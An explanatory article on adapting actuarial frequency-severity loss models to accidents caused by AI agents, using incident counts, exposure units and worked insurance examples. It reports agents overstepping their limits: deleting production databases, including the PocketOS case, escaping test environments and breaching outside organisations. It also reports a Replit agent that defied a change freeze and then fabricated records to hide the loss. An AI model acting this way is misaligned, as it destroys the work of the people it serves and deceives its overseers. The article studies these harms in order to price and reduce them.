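# Frequency-severity loss models applied to AI agent accidents

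## What is a frequency-severity loss model?

A frequency-severity loss model estimates future losses in two parts, the number of damaging events in a year and the cost of each event. Insurers use such models to set premiums. Banks have used them to decide how much capital to hold against fraud, system failures and similar mishaps. Insurers and researchers now want comparable estimates for AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to do things like edit files, send messages or move money, with little or no human approval of each step.

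In April 2026, for example, an agent took nine seconds to delete the main database of PocketOS, an American company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* bases its account largely on that of the founder, Jeremy Crane. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a mismatch in its login credentials. It found and used a connection to the company's cloud provider, Railway, that had permission to delete storage. The latest backups were in the same storage volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest remaining copy was three months old. Railway later recovered the more recent data.

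An underwriter (the person at an insurer who decides whether to accept a risk and at what price) would want to know how often agents do this at firms like PocketOS, and what it costs when they do. The underwriter can't learn either from this accident alone. Information Age reports no dollar figure, and the cost depended on whether Railway could recover the data. If Railway had not recovered it, car rental firms would have lost three months of reservations.

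### The formula

Let N be the number of loss events in a year, and let X₁, X₂ and so on be their costs. The aggregate loss is

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

with S = 0 in a year without events. The expected value of N is the frequency, λ. The cost of a single event, treated as a random quantity, is the severity, X. Actuaries call this the collective risk model. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) contrasts it with the individual risk model, which adds up the losses on a fixed number of contracts. The collective version suits agents better, since one firm's agents may cause several losses in a year or none.

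The expected total follows in two steps. Suppose that exactly n events happen. The total then averages n × E[X], where E[X] is the average cost of an event. Now let n vary from year to year around its own average, λ. The total averages

E[S] = λE[X].

Actual years scatter around that figure because both the count and the costs vary. Shevchenko (2010), in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, gives the general result for the variance, the usual measure of scatter:

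Var(S) = E[N] × Var(X) + Var(N) × (E[X])².

The first term is the part due to uneven costs, the second the part due to an uneven count. Modellers commonly give N a Poisson distribution, which describes events that strike independently of one another at a constant average rate. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, so λ can replace both E[N] and Var(N). Since Var(X) equals E[X²] − (E[X])², the expression shrinks to

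Var(S) = λE[X²].

The square matters a good deal. An event ten times as costly as another adds a hundred times as much to the variance.

Modeling frequency and severity separately shows differences that an average of past annual totals can hide. Three thousand losses of $1,000 every year and one loss of $300 million every century both average $3 million a year, but an insurer with $50 million would survive only the first. Separate modeling also helps because causes often affect only frequency or only severity. *Loss Data Analytics* gives the example of an insurer that relaxes its standards to sell more policies, which can raise frequency without changing severity, while inflation can raise severity without changing frequency.

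Railway's response to the PocketOS accident illustrates the difference between frequency and severity. According to the company's explanation, quoted by the technology site Tom's Hardware, a deletion command sent through its programming interface used to take effect at once, while the same command on its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway extended the 48 hours to both. Agents may still send the wrong command as often as before, but each mistake should now cause a smaller loss. Requiring human confirmation would have targeted frequency instead. Some causes change frequency and severity together, and Zhu (2026) argues in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that an agent's degree of autonomy is one of them.

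### A running example

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms for accidents caused by their AI agents. It expects 100 losses a year, each of at least $10,000, with an average of $30,000. Its expected annual loss is therefore 100 × $30,000 = $3 million. Each firm's equal share would be $3,000 a year, before the insurer adds anything for expenses, capital and profit.

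If the annual number of losses follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 100, most years would have between 80 and 120 losses. If every loss cost exactly $30,000, the annual total would be fairly predictable, with a standard deviation of $300,000, a tenth of its mean. But real losses differ in size, and their minimum and average don't determine how those sizes are distributed.

The cost above the $10,000 minimum might follow an exponential distribution with an average of $20,000. The chance that a loss exceeds a given size would then halve with each additional $13,900 or so. Very large losses would almost never happen, and the standard deviation of the annual total would rise only to about $361,000.

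In another, the chance falls as a power of the size:

P(X > x) = (10,000 / x)^α for x above $10,000.

This is the Pareto distribution, and α is its tail index. An average of $30,000 requires α = 1.5. Doubling the loss size now divides the chance of exceeding it by about 2.8, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. The distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are likely enough to strongly affect totals and averages. If α is 2 or less, E[X²] is infinite and the variance formula gives no usable number. If α is 1 or less, the mean and the expected annual loss are also infinite.

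The same portfolio looks different depending on which summary the insurer reads.

| Measure | Exponential pattern | Pareto pattern, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual total | $3 million | $3 million |
| Single loss exceeded once in 100 years on average | $194,000 | $4.6 million |
| 99.9% quantile of the annual total | about $4.2 million | more than $21 million |

The expected loss is the long-run average, and it is the natural starting point for a premium. No particular year need resemble it.

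A 1-in-100-year loss is the size that losses exceed once every 100 years on average. It is the value of x for which λ × P(X > x) = 1/100, where λ is the average number of losses a year and X is the size of a single loss. With 100 losses a year, this is the size that one loss in 10,000 exceeds. Despite the name, such losses do not occur at regular intervals. Under the Poisson assumption, there is about a 1% chance of one in any year, including the next, and a 37% chance of none in a century. An insurer with ten years of records would have about a 90% chance of finding none in them.

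A year's total losses stay at or below their 99.9% quantile in 999 years out of 1,000 on average, if conditions hold. This quantile differs from the 1-in-1,000-year single loss. In the exponential pattern, that single loss is only about $240,000, and the quantile of the total is higher because a bad year consists of many ordinary losses. In the Pareto pattern, a single loss above $21.5 million has a 0.1% chance of occurring in any given year, so the quantile of the total can't be lower than $21.5 million. For heavy tails, the largest single loss nearly determines the quantile by itself.

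Few realistic severity distributions allow an exact formula for these quantiles, so modellers estimate them by simulation. In the simplest procedure, which Shevchenko describes, a computer draws a number of events from the frequency distribution, draws that many costs from the severity distribution, and adds them to get one year's total. It repeats this at least 100,000 times for a 99.9% quantile. With 100,000 simulated years, the estimate is the hundredth-largest total. Simulating more years reduces the simulation noise but not the insurer's uncertainty about λ or α.

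### What the model assumes

The short formulas depend on conditions that Shevchenko lists: the severities are independent of one another and come from the same distribution, the number of events is independent of their severities, and the parameters are known. Using a Poisson distribution for the number of events also assumes that events occur at a steady rate and do not trigger one another.

Agents fit none of these assumptions well. Many agents run on the same few models, so one fault could cause losses at many firms at once. Their losses are also unlikely to follow a single distribution. As Zhu points out, an agent that drafts text under supervision and an agent that sends payments may share a model and still expose their owners to very different losses. Modeling each kind of activity separately would help, but it leaves little data for each model. Banks, for example, sort their operational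 losses into eight business lines and seven event types, for 56 cells in total. If the 100 annual losses in the running example were sorted this way, each cell would have fewer than two on average.

If autonomy raises both frequency and severity, the assumption that N and X are independent also fails. In years when firms give their agents more autonomy, losses are more frequent and typically larger, so bad years are worse than the formula predicts.

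Stable conditions may be the hardest assumption to accept. Within days of the PocketOS accident, Railway changed the interface that had made it possible, so a claims record from before the change describes a system that no longer exists. Shevchenko also assumes, for convenience, that the parameters are known. Serious agent accidents are rare, large losses with a short history, and Shevchenko warns that uncertainty about the parameters can matter greatly for such losses.

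These problems don't rule out the method, since actuaries routinely relax its assumptions. For instance, they replace the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial, which allows counts to vary more from year to year. But each relaxation adds something that must be estimated from the data.

### Three fields that use the method

Among established uses of frequency-severity models, bank operational risk is the closest in subject to AI agent accidents. Basel II, the international capital rules for banks, defined it as the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from external events, which is broad enough to cover losses caused by a bank's own AI agent. Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae (2010), in *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk*, describe the loss distribution approach, in which a bank fitted one distribution to the number of its losses and another to their size, combined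 them, and based its capital on the 99.9% quantile of the annual total. Insurers use the same mathematics, and *Computing the aggregate loss distribution based on numerical inversion* (2017) treats bank capital and insurance portfolios as one problem. Some operational losses were extreme, such as those caused by rogue traders at Barings and Société Générale. Del Moral, Peters and Vergé (2012), in *An introduction to stochastic particle integration methods*, note that the severity models of interest for such losses include some with an infinite mean. Horbenko and colleagues show that if a bank takes its 99.9% quantile directly from 5,000 recorded losses, five extreme outliers are enough to make the estimate meaningless. Regulators later stopped allowing banks to set this capital with their own models.

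Cyber insurance covers losses such as data theft, extortion and the interruption of business after an attack. Most writers on AI insurance use it as a precedent because it also began with almost no claims history. According to Zhu, cyber insurers relied on exposure assessments, scenarios, catastrophe models and the support of reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) well before they had extensive data. He expects agent insurance to develop the same way. He describes an insurer's agent business as a combination of frequent, smaller operational losses and rare, very large ones that affect many customers at once, and says its capital has to allow for both. The comparison is imperfect because a cyber policy usually requires a security breach or a similar trigger, and there may be none when an agent deletes a database using valid credentials.

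Loss records for hurricanes, earthquakes and other catastrophes are short compared with the interval between disasters, so catastrophe modellers use simulation as well as past claims. For hurricanes, they simulate thousands of years of possible storms, work out the wind at each insured building, estimate the damage and add up what the policies would pay. Frequency comes from the simulated hazard, and severity from the damage estimate. Modellers commonly express the results as 1-in-N-year losses. For AI agents, the closest equivalent so far is the library of loss scenarios that Zhu recommends, such as fraud by an agent or an outage at a shared supplier. Nobody has a theory of when an agent will go wrong that is as well tested as the storm physics used in hurricane models.

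### Who wants these estimates, and for what

Insurers want frequency-severity models mainly to set premiums. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an assessment of generative AI against nine standard criteria of insurability by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body. Generative AI failed three outright: maximum possible loss, loss frequency, and the insurer's ability to see what its customer is doing. The first two correspond to the tail of the model's severity distribution and its frequency parameter, λ. Many insurers have responded by pulling back from AI coverage. CSIS cites a report in The Information that US state insurance commissioners approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The specialist products on sale cover at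 most $25–50 million per customer.

Insurers still carry agent risk despite exclusions. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that this risk is largely unpriced in existing policies, and Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, cites the report's estimate that more than 90% of the exposure may lie in policies never designed for it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the report, sells agent insurance and so has an interest in a large figure. The worry is still reasonable, because an insurer that has not priced a risk has probably not set aside capital for it. Setting capital is the second use of loss estimates, and it depends far more on the high quantile than on the average.

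The remaining use of a frequency-severity model is to improve safety. Fire insurers founded the American body that still drafts fire codes, and CSIS hopes AI insurers could likewise promote safety by offering cover in return for good practice. To do that sensibly, an insurer has to know which precautions reduce losses and by how much.

The same arithmetic can be applied to a single action. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes intervening when a review would save more than it costs, counting both the avoided claim and the capital the insurer would otherwise hold against extreme losses. Suppose an agent is about to delete a storage volume, with a 1-in-10,000 chance that the deletion is a mistake costing $100,000. The expected loss is $10, so a $5 check pays for itself and a $20 check does not, unless the saving in capital makes up the difference. This calculation requires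 estimates of both the probability and the cost of a mistake.

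## What is recorded about AI agent accidents and their cost?

The public record of AI agent accidents consists of a few detailed accounts and several databases that mostly cover other kinds of AI harm. None of the detailed accounts below includes a cost figure. The databases contain some dollar figures, but these are mostly for fraud committed with fake voices and videos, and they don't help estimate the cost of an accident such as an agent deleting a company's database.

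### The best-documented accidents

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, which sells tools for building software with AI, deleted a customer's production database, the live copy that a business runs on. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on agent insurance led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the agent had instructions to freeze all changes, and after the deletion it made up about 4,000 records to cover the loss. The report gives no cost, but the false records would have increased it, since whoever restores such a database has to find and remove them as well as replace the missing data.

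The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 is better documented, but its cost is just as unclear. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* uses the accident as its main example but gives no dollar figure either. At least three parties would each put a different cost on the accident: PocketOS, the car rental firms whose bookings it held, and Railway, which had to recover the data. If no insurance policy covers a deletion that involves no intruder, the accident won't appear in insurers' claims data, however much it cost.

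Some losses are hard to price even in principle. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li, an actuary, describes how OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer, deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. An inbox has no market price, and its value depends on what was in it and whether copies exist elsewhere. Li adds that it was difficult to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, because agents leave little record of their actions.

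The most publicised cases of 2026 happened at AI laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies without direct human instruction, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a series of alarming announcements from AI companies over these months.

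Reuters writes that the incidents caused no reported damage, but they may still have cost money, because a company that finds an intruder normally has to investigate and secure its systems. Cyber policies commonly cover that work. An insurer of ordinary firms can't simply add these cases to its count, because they happened in tests run by laboratories rather than in customers' daily use. AIUC's report recommends that a loss database record whether a system was already deployed when it failed.

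### What counts as one event

To count accidents, an analyst must first decide where one ends and the next begins. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another during a test and that about 700 of them joined the attack. An analyst could record this as one event or as 700.

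Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an attack happens once a year on average and costs the victim $7 million each time. An analyst who counts attacks gets a frequency of 1 and a severity of $7 million, while one who counts agents gets a frequency of 700 and a severity of $10,000. The expected annual loss, λE[X], is $7 million either way.

The Poisson formula for the variance, λE[X²], gives a standard deviation for the annual total of $7 million when the analyst counts attacks and about $265,000 when the analyst counts agents. The second figure is too low because the formula treats the 700 small losses as independent, when they occur together or not at all. An insurer that relied on it would hold far too little capital.

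The choice also affects what a policy pays. Many policies have a deductible, an amount that the customer bears on each event before the insurer pays. If the deductible is $25,000, the insurer would pay nothing for 700 separate losses of $10,000, but would pay for a single loss of $7 million, up to the policy's limit.

An insurer that covers individual firms can sensibly count one event for each organisation that suffers a loss from the same cause. Under this rule, the Hugging Face attack is one event, however many agents took part, and Anthropic's disclosure covers three. A reinsurer that covers many firms' losses might count those three as one if they had a common cause. Aggregation clauses in insurance contracts set out what several losses must have in common to count as one. AIUC's report suggests that insurers specify this for AI.

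Long-lasting accidents need the same rule. AIUC's report notes that agents often fail silently, appearing to work while producing plausible but wrong output. If an agent issues mistaken refunds for three weeks before anyone notices, the firm has suffered one event with one cause, even though it made hundreds of wrong payments. A useful record would therefore need the dates the trouble started and ended.

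Public databases don't necessarily count losses the way an insurer would. The AI Incident Database has a single entry, number 1798, for an alleged scheme in which impersonations of executives helped defraud companies worldwide of about $129 million. An insurer would want to record each company's loss separately. Treating the entry as one loss of $129 million would understate frequency and overstate severity.

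### What the databases count

The main public collection is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that takes submissions from anyone and indexes "harms or near harms" from AI systems in real use. By November 2026 its incident numbers had reached 1814. Its front page then showed five incidents. In two of them, chatbots had allegedly contributed to a suicide plan and a death. The others were mistaken arrests involving a licence plate reader, a court's apparently AI-assisted draft conviction, and the $129 million fraud. None involved an agent acting through software tools.

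Larger samples look much the same. Researchers at Cybernews, a technology news site, analysed the 346 incidents in the database for 2025. According to Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety*, 179 of these involved deepfakes (synthetic voices, images or videos of real people) and another 37 involved violent or unsafe content.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts 133 incidents from May to November 2025 by type of threat. Misuse accounted for 81, unreliable outputs for 36 and problems with third-party components for 7. The taxonomy is meant to cover agents, but it has no category for harmful actions an agent takes by mistake. A deletion like PocketOS's might be counted under unreliable outputs, alongside invented facts and faulty summaries. The figures call for some caution because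 the paper's method section gives a different period and a different ranking of the categories.

The largest breakdown covers 713 incidents from the AI Incident Database and 249 lawsuits from a separate litigation database, all involving generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It comes from *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson wrote for RAND, an American research institute. Sellers (2026) reported it on 1 October in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*.

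*RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports 713 incidents, of which 599, or 84%, involve misinformation and deepfakes. If the categories don't overlap, at most 114 of the incidents are agent accidents, and probably far fewer. Of the 249 lawsuits, 150 concern intellectual property or the training of models. These are mostly disputes about how developers built their systems and have little to do with what an agent did at a customer's firm. RAND also names six root causes, such as model error and security vulnerabilities, but none is specific to agents. Sellers says firms that deploy AI "barely register in the data yet".

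The MIT AI Incident Tracker reclassifies cases from the AI Incident Database. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) cites MIT counts of 179 incidents for 2023, 307 for 2024 and 453 for 2025. Cybernews found only 346 for 2025, and late additions to the database may explain part of the gap. Insurance claims can also arrive long after the event, so insurers add an allowance for losses that have happened but that nobody has reported yet.

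The tracker appears to sort incidents by financial loss. Citing it, Gallagher, an insurance broker, reports a steady rise since late 2022 in incidents with direct losses above $1 million. This size band is more useful than the other breakdowns, but it is a poor substitute for the amount of each loss. In the Pareto example with α = 1.5, one in every thousand losses above $1 million also exceeds $100 million. A loss just above $1 million and one above $100 million would fall in the same band, although the second could ruin an insurer that would easily survive the first. Gallagher's figure also covers AI incidents in general, so it can't be used to count the large losses that came from agents.

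The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that covers AI incidents and also hazards, which are events that could have led to harm. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* describes a study by Martin Eling, an insurance economist, that uses the OECD data and three other databases of incidents and litigation. Problems of accountability appear in 95.5% of documented incidents in the OECD data, so that label doesn't help an underwriter tell one incident from another.

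Physical harm was more than twice as common in incidents involving systems without human oversight as in those involving fully supervised systems. Of these breakdowns, the one by oversight comes closest to identifying agents, but it is a poor proxy because an unsupervised system could be a driverless car or a program that scores loan applications. Eling also found that recorded cases grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year, depending on the database. He warns against reading such figures as actuarial loss estimates, since they reflect reporting habits, wider use of AI and changes in coverage as well as risk.

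AIUC's report similarly finds that public data is biased and lacks "the granular detail needed for pricing". According to the report, a proper database would include estimated losses, the type of system, the kind of harm, the cause and, where available, logs of what the agent did.

### Where the dollar figures are

Fraud reports often include the amount lost because it is largely the sum the victim sent. Voice&Data mentions a woman in Florida who lost $15,000 to a fake of her daughter's voice, and a British widow who lost about £500,000 to someone impersonating an actor. Infosecurity Magazine cites a $25.6 million deepfake fraud at the engineering firm Arup. In all three cases, criminals used AI to deceive people. When an agent deletes a database by mistake, there is no such payment for an investigator to look up.

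Insurers' claims files also record amounts. Allianz Commercial, which insures large companies, is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros, according to IT-Online. Its examples are accidents involving allegedly defective vehicle safety systems and lawsuits by shareholders who accuse executives of misleading them about AI, neither of which resembles what happened at Replit or PocketOS.

Allianz notes that insurers may also record AI losses as cyber, product liability, directors' liability or crime claims, and that it can be hard to establish whether AI played a part. For example, an agent's mistaken payment could look much like an ordinary accounting error. Allianz says AI would not currently rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers in claims data. This is consistent with either few AI losses or many that were not labelled as such.

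Allianz has proposed four categories to make the labels more consistent. In a direct AI loss, the AI system is the main cause, as at PocketOS. The other categories are losses in which AI is one of several factors, losses from attacks that AI makes easier, and losses that grow because a firm depends on AI and has no adequate fallback. These labels would let an insurer separate direct losses from deepfake fraud, but the insurer would still have to separate losses caused by agents from those caused by chatbots that give bad advice.

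### What a severity figure has to include

A firm whose agent destroys data has to pay to find out what happened and restore the files. It may also lose business while its systems are down. Reuters reports that business interruption is commonly the largest part of a cyber claim, ahead of costs such as system recovery, forensic investigation and legal fees. If the same is true of agent accidents, the time a firm spends offline could affect the cost more than the amount of data it loses.

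Harm to other people adds to the firm's cost if the firm has to compensate them. AIUC's report separates first-party losses, which fall on the policyholder's own systems, operations and reputation, from legal liability to customers, business partners and the public. Lawsuits can take months or years, and many end in settlements whose terms never become public. A severity figure from the month of the accident may therefore leave out the most expensive part of the loss.

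The cost of an accident depends on whose losses are counted. In an invented example, a firm's agent deletes its booking database. The firm spends $40,000 on recovery and loses $60,000 in profit. Its customers lose $250,000, of which the firm reimburses $100,000. The firm's insurance policy has a $25,000 deductible and pays at most $100,000 for accidents caused by AI.

| Whose cost | What it includes | Amount |
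|---|---|---|
| The insurer's | The firm's cost after the deductible, up to the limit | $100,000 |
| The firm's, before insurance | Recovery, lost profit and compensation | $200,000 |
| Everyone's together | Recovery, lost profit and the customers' full loss | $350,000 |

The last row excludes the compensation because it only moves money from the firm to its customers, and the row already includes their full loss. The total would be lower if competitors had picked up the business the firm lost.

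Insurers normally try to model the firm's cost first and then apply the terms of the policy. Working backwards from payments is harder, because every loss above the limit produces the same payment. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of $5 million in total cover that might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. A $500,000 payment could therefore reflect a loss many times that size, and losses that large determine how heavy the tail is.

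Near misses need separate treatment. In one case in AIUC's report, an agent gained access to read and change data on the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform, which has more than 40,000 users. The report mentions no resulting loss. Such cases are worth recording because they show how accidents begin, and the report recommends that insurers pool them along with actual losses. But counting them in the frequency while leaving them out of the severity can distort an estimate.

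Suppose the customers of the insurer with 100 losses a year, averaging $30,000 each, also have 300 near misses that cost nothing. If the insurer counts all 400 events, the average cost falls to $7,500 and the expected annual loss is still $3 million. But if it multiplies 400 events by the $30,000 average from its claims, it gets $12 million, which is four times too much. This mistake is easy to make with the available data because the AI Incident Database includes near harms and the OECD monitor includes hazards, while claims files mostly contain events that cost money.

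Harm to society can also be large when the insured cost is zero. According to AIUC's report, public databases include diffuse harms that insurers can't cover because nobody can sue over them. A fake video that misleads voters may be one example. An accident like PocketOS's can instead cause heavy losses for one firm and its customers that hardly anyone else notices. An insurer needs to know the cost to the firm to set a premium, while a government deciding whether agents need stricter rules would want to know the harm to everyone, including people who are never compensated.

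## How are incident counts turned into a frequency?

To turn a count of incidents into a frequency, an analyst must divide it by the amount of activity that could have caused them. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on AI evaluation, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The paper takes the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check it. That may be true, but the count would also have risen if AI had become safer while people used it far more.

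Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that can raise a raw count: more reporting, more use of AI, and more harm per use. An insurer needs to know about each of them separately. If E is the exposure and r is the expected number of losses per unit of exposure, the frequency is

λ = rE.

In the running example, 1,000 firms have 100 losses a year, or 0.1 per firm. If each firm runs its agents 10,000 times a year, that is also 10 losses per million runs. If the firms then triple their use of agents, the forecast is still 100 losses using the rate per firm, but 300 using the rate per run. If the rate per run is the stable one, an insurer that still charged each firm $3,000 would collect $3 million and expect to pay $9 million.

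### Choosing a unit of exposure

Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur", so losses should rise in proportion to the unit used to measure it. Insured firms are easy to count, but AIUC's report on agent insurance points out that one firm may occasionally summarise documents with AI while another runs fleets of customer-service agents. AIUC recommends tying premiums to usage and cites anecdotal evidence that usage jumps when a company moves from a pilot to full production.

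Agent runs are closer to the opportunity for harm, but they have no standard length. Anthropic reports that the runs in which its models broke into other organisations each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, accounts for differences in length, but models that reason extensively can use far more tokens for a slightly better answer. Spending is recorded in a firm's accounts, but falling prices mean that the same money buys more activity each year, and spending figures leave out models that firms run themselves.

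For accidents like PocketOS's, the best unit is probably the number of deletions that agents attempt, and for wrongful transactions, the number of payments. AIUC's report proposes that insurers get counts of such high-impact actions from model providers. Until they do, analysts have to use proxies, some of them very rough. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses miles driven in California as the exposure for self-driving cars. For deepfakes, it uses the number of stars the relevant software has on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

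Incidents and exposure also have to cover the same period. The same paper notes that databases typically date incidents by when they were reported, which can be months after they happened. If usage quadruples in a year, it grows by about 41% in three months. Dividing incidents from three months ago by today's usage would understate the rate by nearly 30%.

The choice of exposure can change a rate by a factor of thousands. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which the company's model Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three breaches, involving six runs, and later found a fourth, involving one more run, among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, many from work unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case as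 serious.

| What Anthropic found | Exposure | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 breaches | 141,006 test runs | 21 |
| 6 runs involved in a breach | 141,006 test runs | 43 |
| 4 breaches | about 481 million transcripts | 0.008 |

All four breaches happened in tests built by one outside partner, whose misconfigured environments gave Claude access to the internet. When Anthropic recreated one of these situations in simulation, the model Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. These figures don't give the rate for ordinary customers, who rarely ask Claude to attack anything and who use versions with safeguards that the test versions lacked. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that a count of self-driving car crashes is not an estimate of risk until someone defines the driving it came from.

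### Poisson and negative binomial counts

If every unit of exposure carries the same small risk, independently of the others, the number of losses follows a Poisson distribution:

P(N = k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, with λ = rE.

The natural estimate of r is the count divided by the exposure. Its relative precision depends on the number of events, however large the exposure. A 95% confidence interval for the expected number of losses runs from about 81 to 122 after 100 losses, and from about 0.6 to 8.8 after three. Anthropic's first search is therefore consistent with a rate of 4 to 62 breaches per million test runs, even if the Poisson assumptions hold.

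The assumptions behind the Poisson distribution often fail for events of this kind. *Malware in the Future* (2017) examined 366 weeks of cyber events detected by security analysts and found a variance about 15 times the mean, whereas the two are equal in a Poisson distribution. *Real Output Costs of Financial Crises* (2012), which applies the banks' loss distribution approach to whole economies, found that the variance in the number of crises was about 16 times the mean. Both sets of events came in clusters, with some quiet periods and some very bad ones.

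The usual remedy is the negative binomial distribution, a common choice for insurance claims according to *Telematics Combined Actuarial Neural Networks for Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Claim Count Data* (2023). *Evidence synthesis for count distributions based on heterogeneous and incomplete aggregated data* (2013) explains it as a Poisson distribution whose rate is itself random. Each year's rate comes from a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values, with mean λ and variance φλ². The variance of the count is then

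Var(N) = λ + φλ².

The parameter φ measures the clustering, and the distribution becomes Poisson as φ approaches zero. If φ is 0.25 in the running example, the standard deviation of the yearly rate is half its mean. The insurer still expects 100 losses a year, but the range that covers 95% of years widens from about 80–120 losses to roughly 25–220. If severity follows the exponential pattern, the standard deviation of the annual total rises from $361,000 to about $1.54 million. The expected total is still $3 million, so an insurer that ignored clustering could set the right average premium and hold far too little capital.

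Agent accidents are likely to occur in clusters. Many firms may adopt the same faulty release in the same week. An agent that fails may retry the action that caused the trouble, and several agents may work on one task, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's first disclosure were repeats of a single test, and all four attacked the same company.

Counts published by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, show this more directly. The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. If those actions had been independent and equally likely in every run, about 18 runs would have contained at least one, but only 10 did. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two actions and runs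 of Mythos 5 for the other 17. Some agents also left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse, so separate runs weren't necessarily independent. The institute had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the counts are better evidence of clustering than of how often agents misbehave at ordinary firms.

Counting one event per affected organisation, as an insurer would, removes the clusters caused by retries and teams of agents, but not those caused by a bad release that hundreds of firms use. The negative binomial can allow for the resulting bad years, but estimating φ requires counts from many comparable periods, and insurers have few of those for agents.

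### A record with no accidents

Most firms that apply for agent insurance will probably have no serious accident to report. For these firms, an insurer can calculate how high the true accident rate could be without making that record surprising. This is more useful than dividing zero by the number of runs, which gives a rate of zero and would imply that the insurance should be free.

If each run independently has a probability p of causing a serious accident, the chance of none in n runs is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives np = −ln(0.05), which is about 3. So if n runs produce no serious accidents, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. *Very Fast Streaming Submodular Function Maximization* (2020) calls this bound the "Rule of Three" and uses it to decide when a data stream is unlikely to contain anything new.

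One million clean runs thus put the upper bound at 3 accidents per million runs, which still allows up to 3,000 accidents in a billion runs. At $100,000 each, they would cost $300 million, or 30 cents a run. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but if it were higher, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. An insurer that wants a single best estimate needs outside evidence, for example by starting with an expert's estimate and revising it as clean runs accumulate.

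Showing that accidents are very rare takes an enormous amount of activity. To show with 95% confidence that serious accidents happen less than once in 100 million runs, a firm would need about 300 million runs without one. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, comparing rare, severe outcomes in automated driving similarly requires hundreds of millions of miles of exposure.

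Clustering weakens the bound further. Under the negative binomial, the chance of no accidents is (1 + φλ)^(−1/φ). Suppose all million runs used one release, and releases vary so much that the standard deviation of their accident rates equals the mean, so φ = 1. This chance is then 1/(1 + λ), which falls to 5% only when λ reaches 19. A million runs without an accident would therefore be consistent with an average of up to 19 accidents per million across releases, about six times the usual bound, because the release used may have been unusually safe.

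The bound also assumes that future runs resemble past ones, with similar models, tasks, permissions and safeguards. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, and the earliest breach it has reported dates from January 2026. It added tests and models throughout that period, so a clean record from 2025 would have been weak evidence about 2026. The bound further assumes that the firm notices its accidents. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure, the two it had managed to contact had not detected the intrusion. If a firm notices only half of its serious accidents, its upper bound doubles to 6/n.

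### Are incidents falling relative to use?

The most ambitious attempt to divide AI incidents by usage is in Appendix 1 of AIUC's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026, lead author Cristian Trout). AIUC wanted an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. It could not calculate an absolute rate from the public data, so it compared the growth in incidents with the growth in usage from 2023 to 2025.

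The incident index combines four series. The first is the number of generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, and the second is the number of lawsuits over generative AI systems, of which there were 173 in the three years. The other two come from company disclosures. OpenAI's series covers complaints received under EU law, its own content moderation, and reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Anthropic's covers account bans and reports to the same centre.

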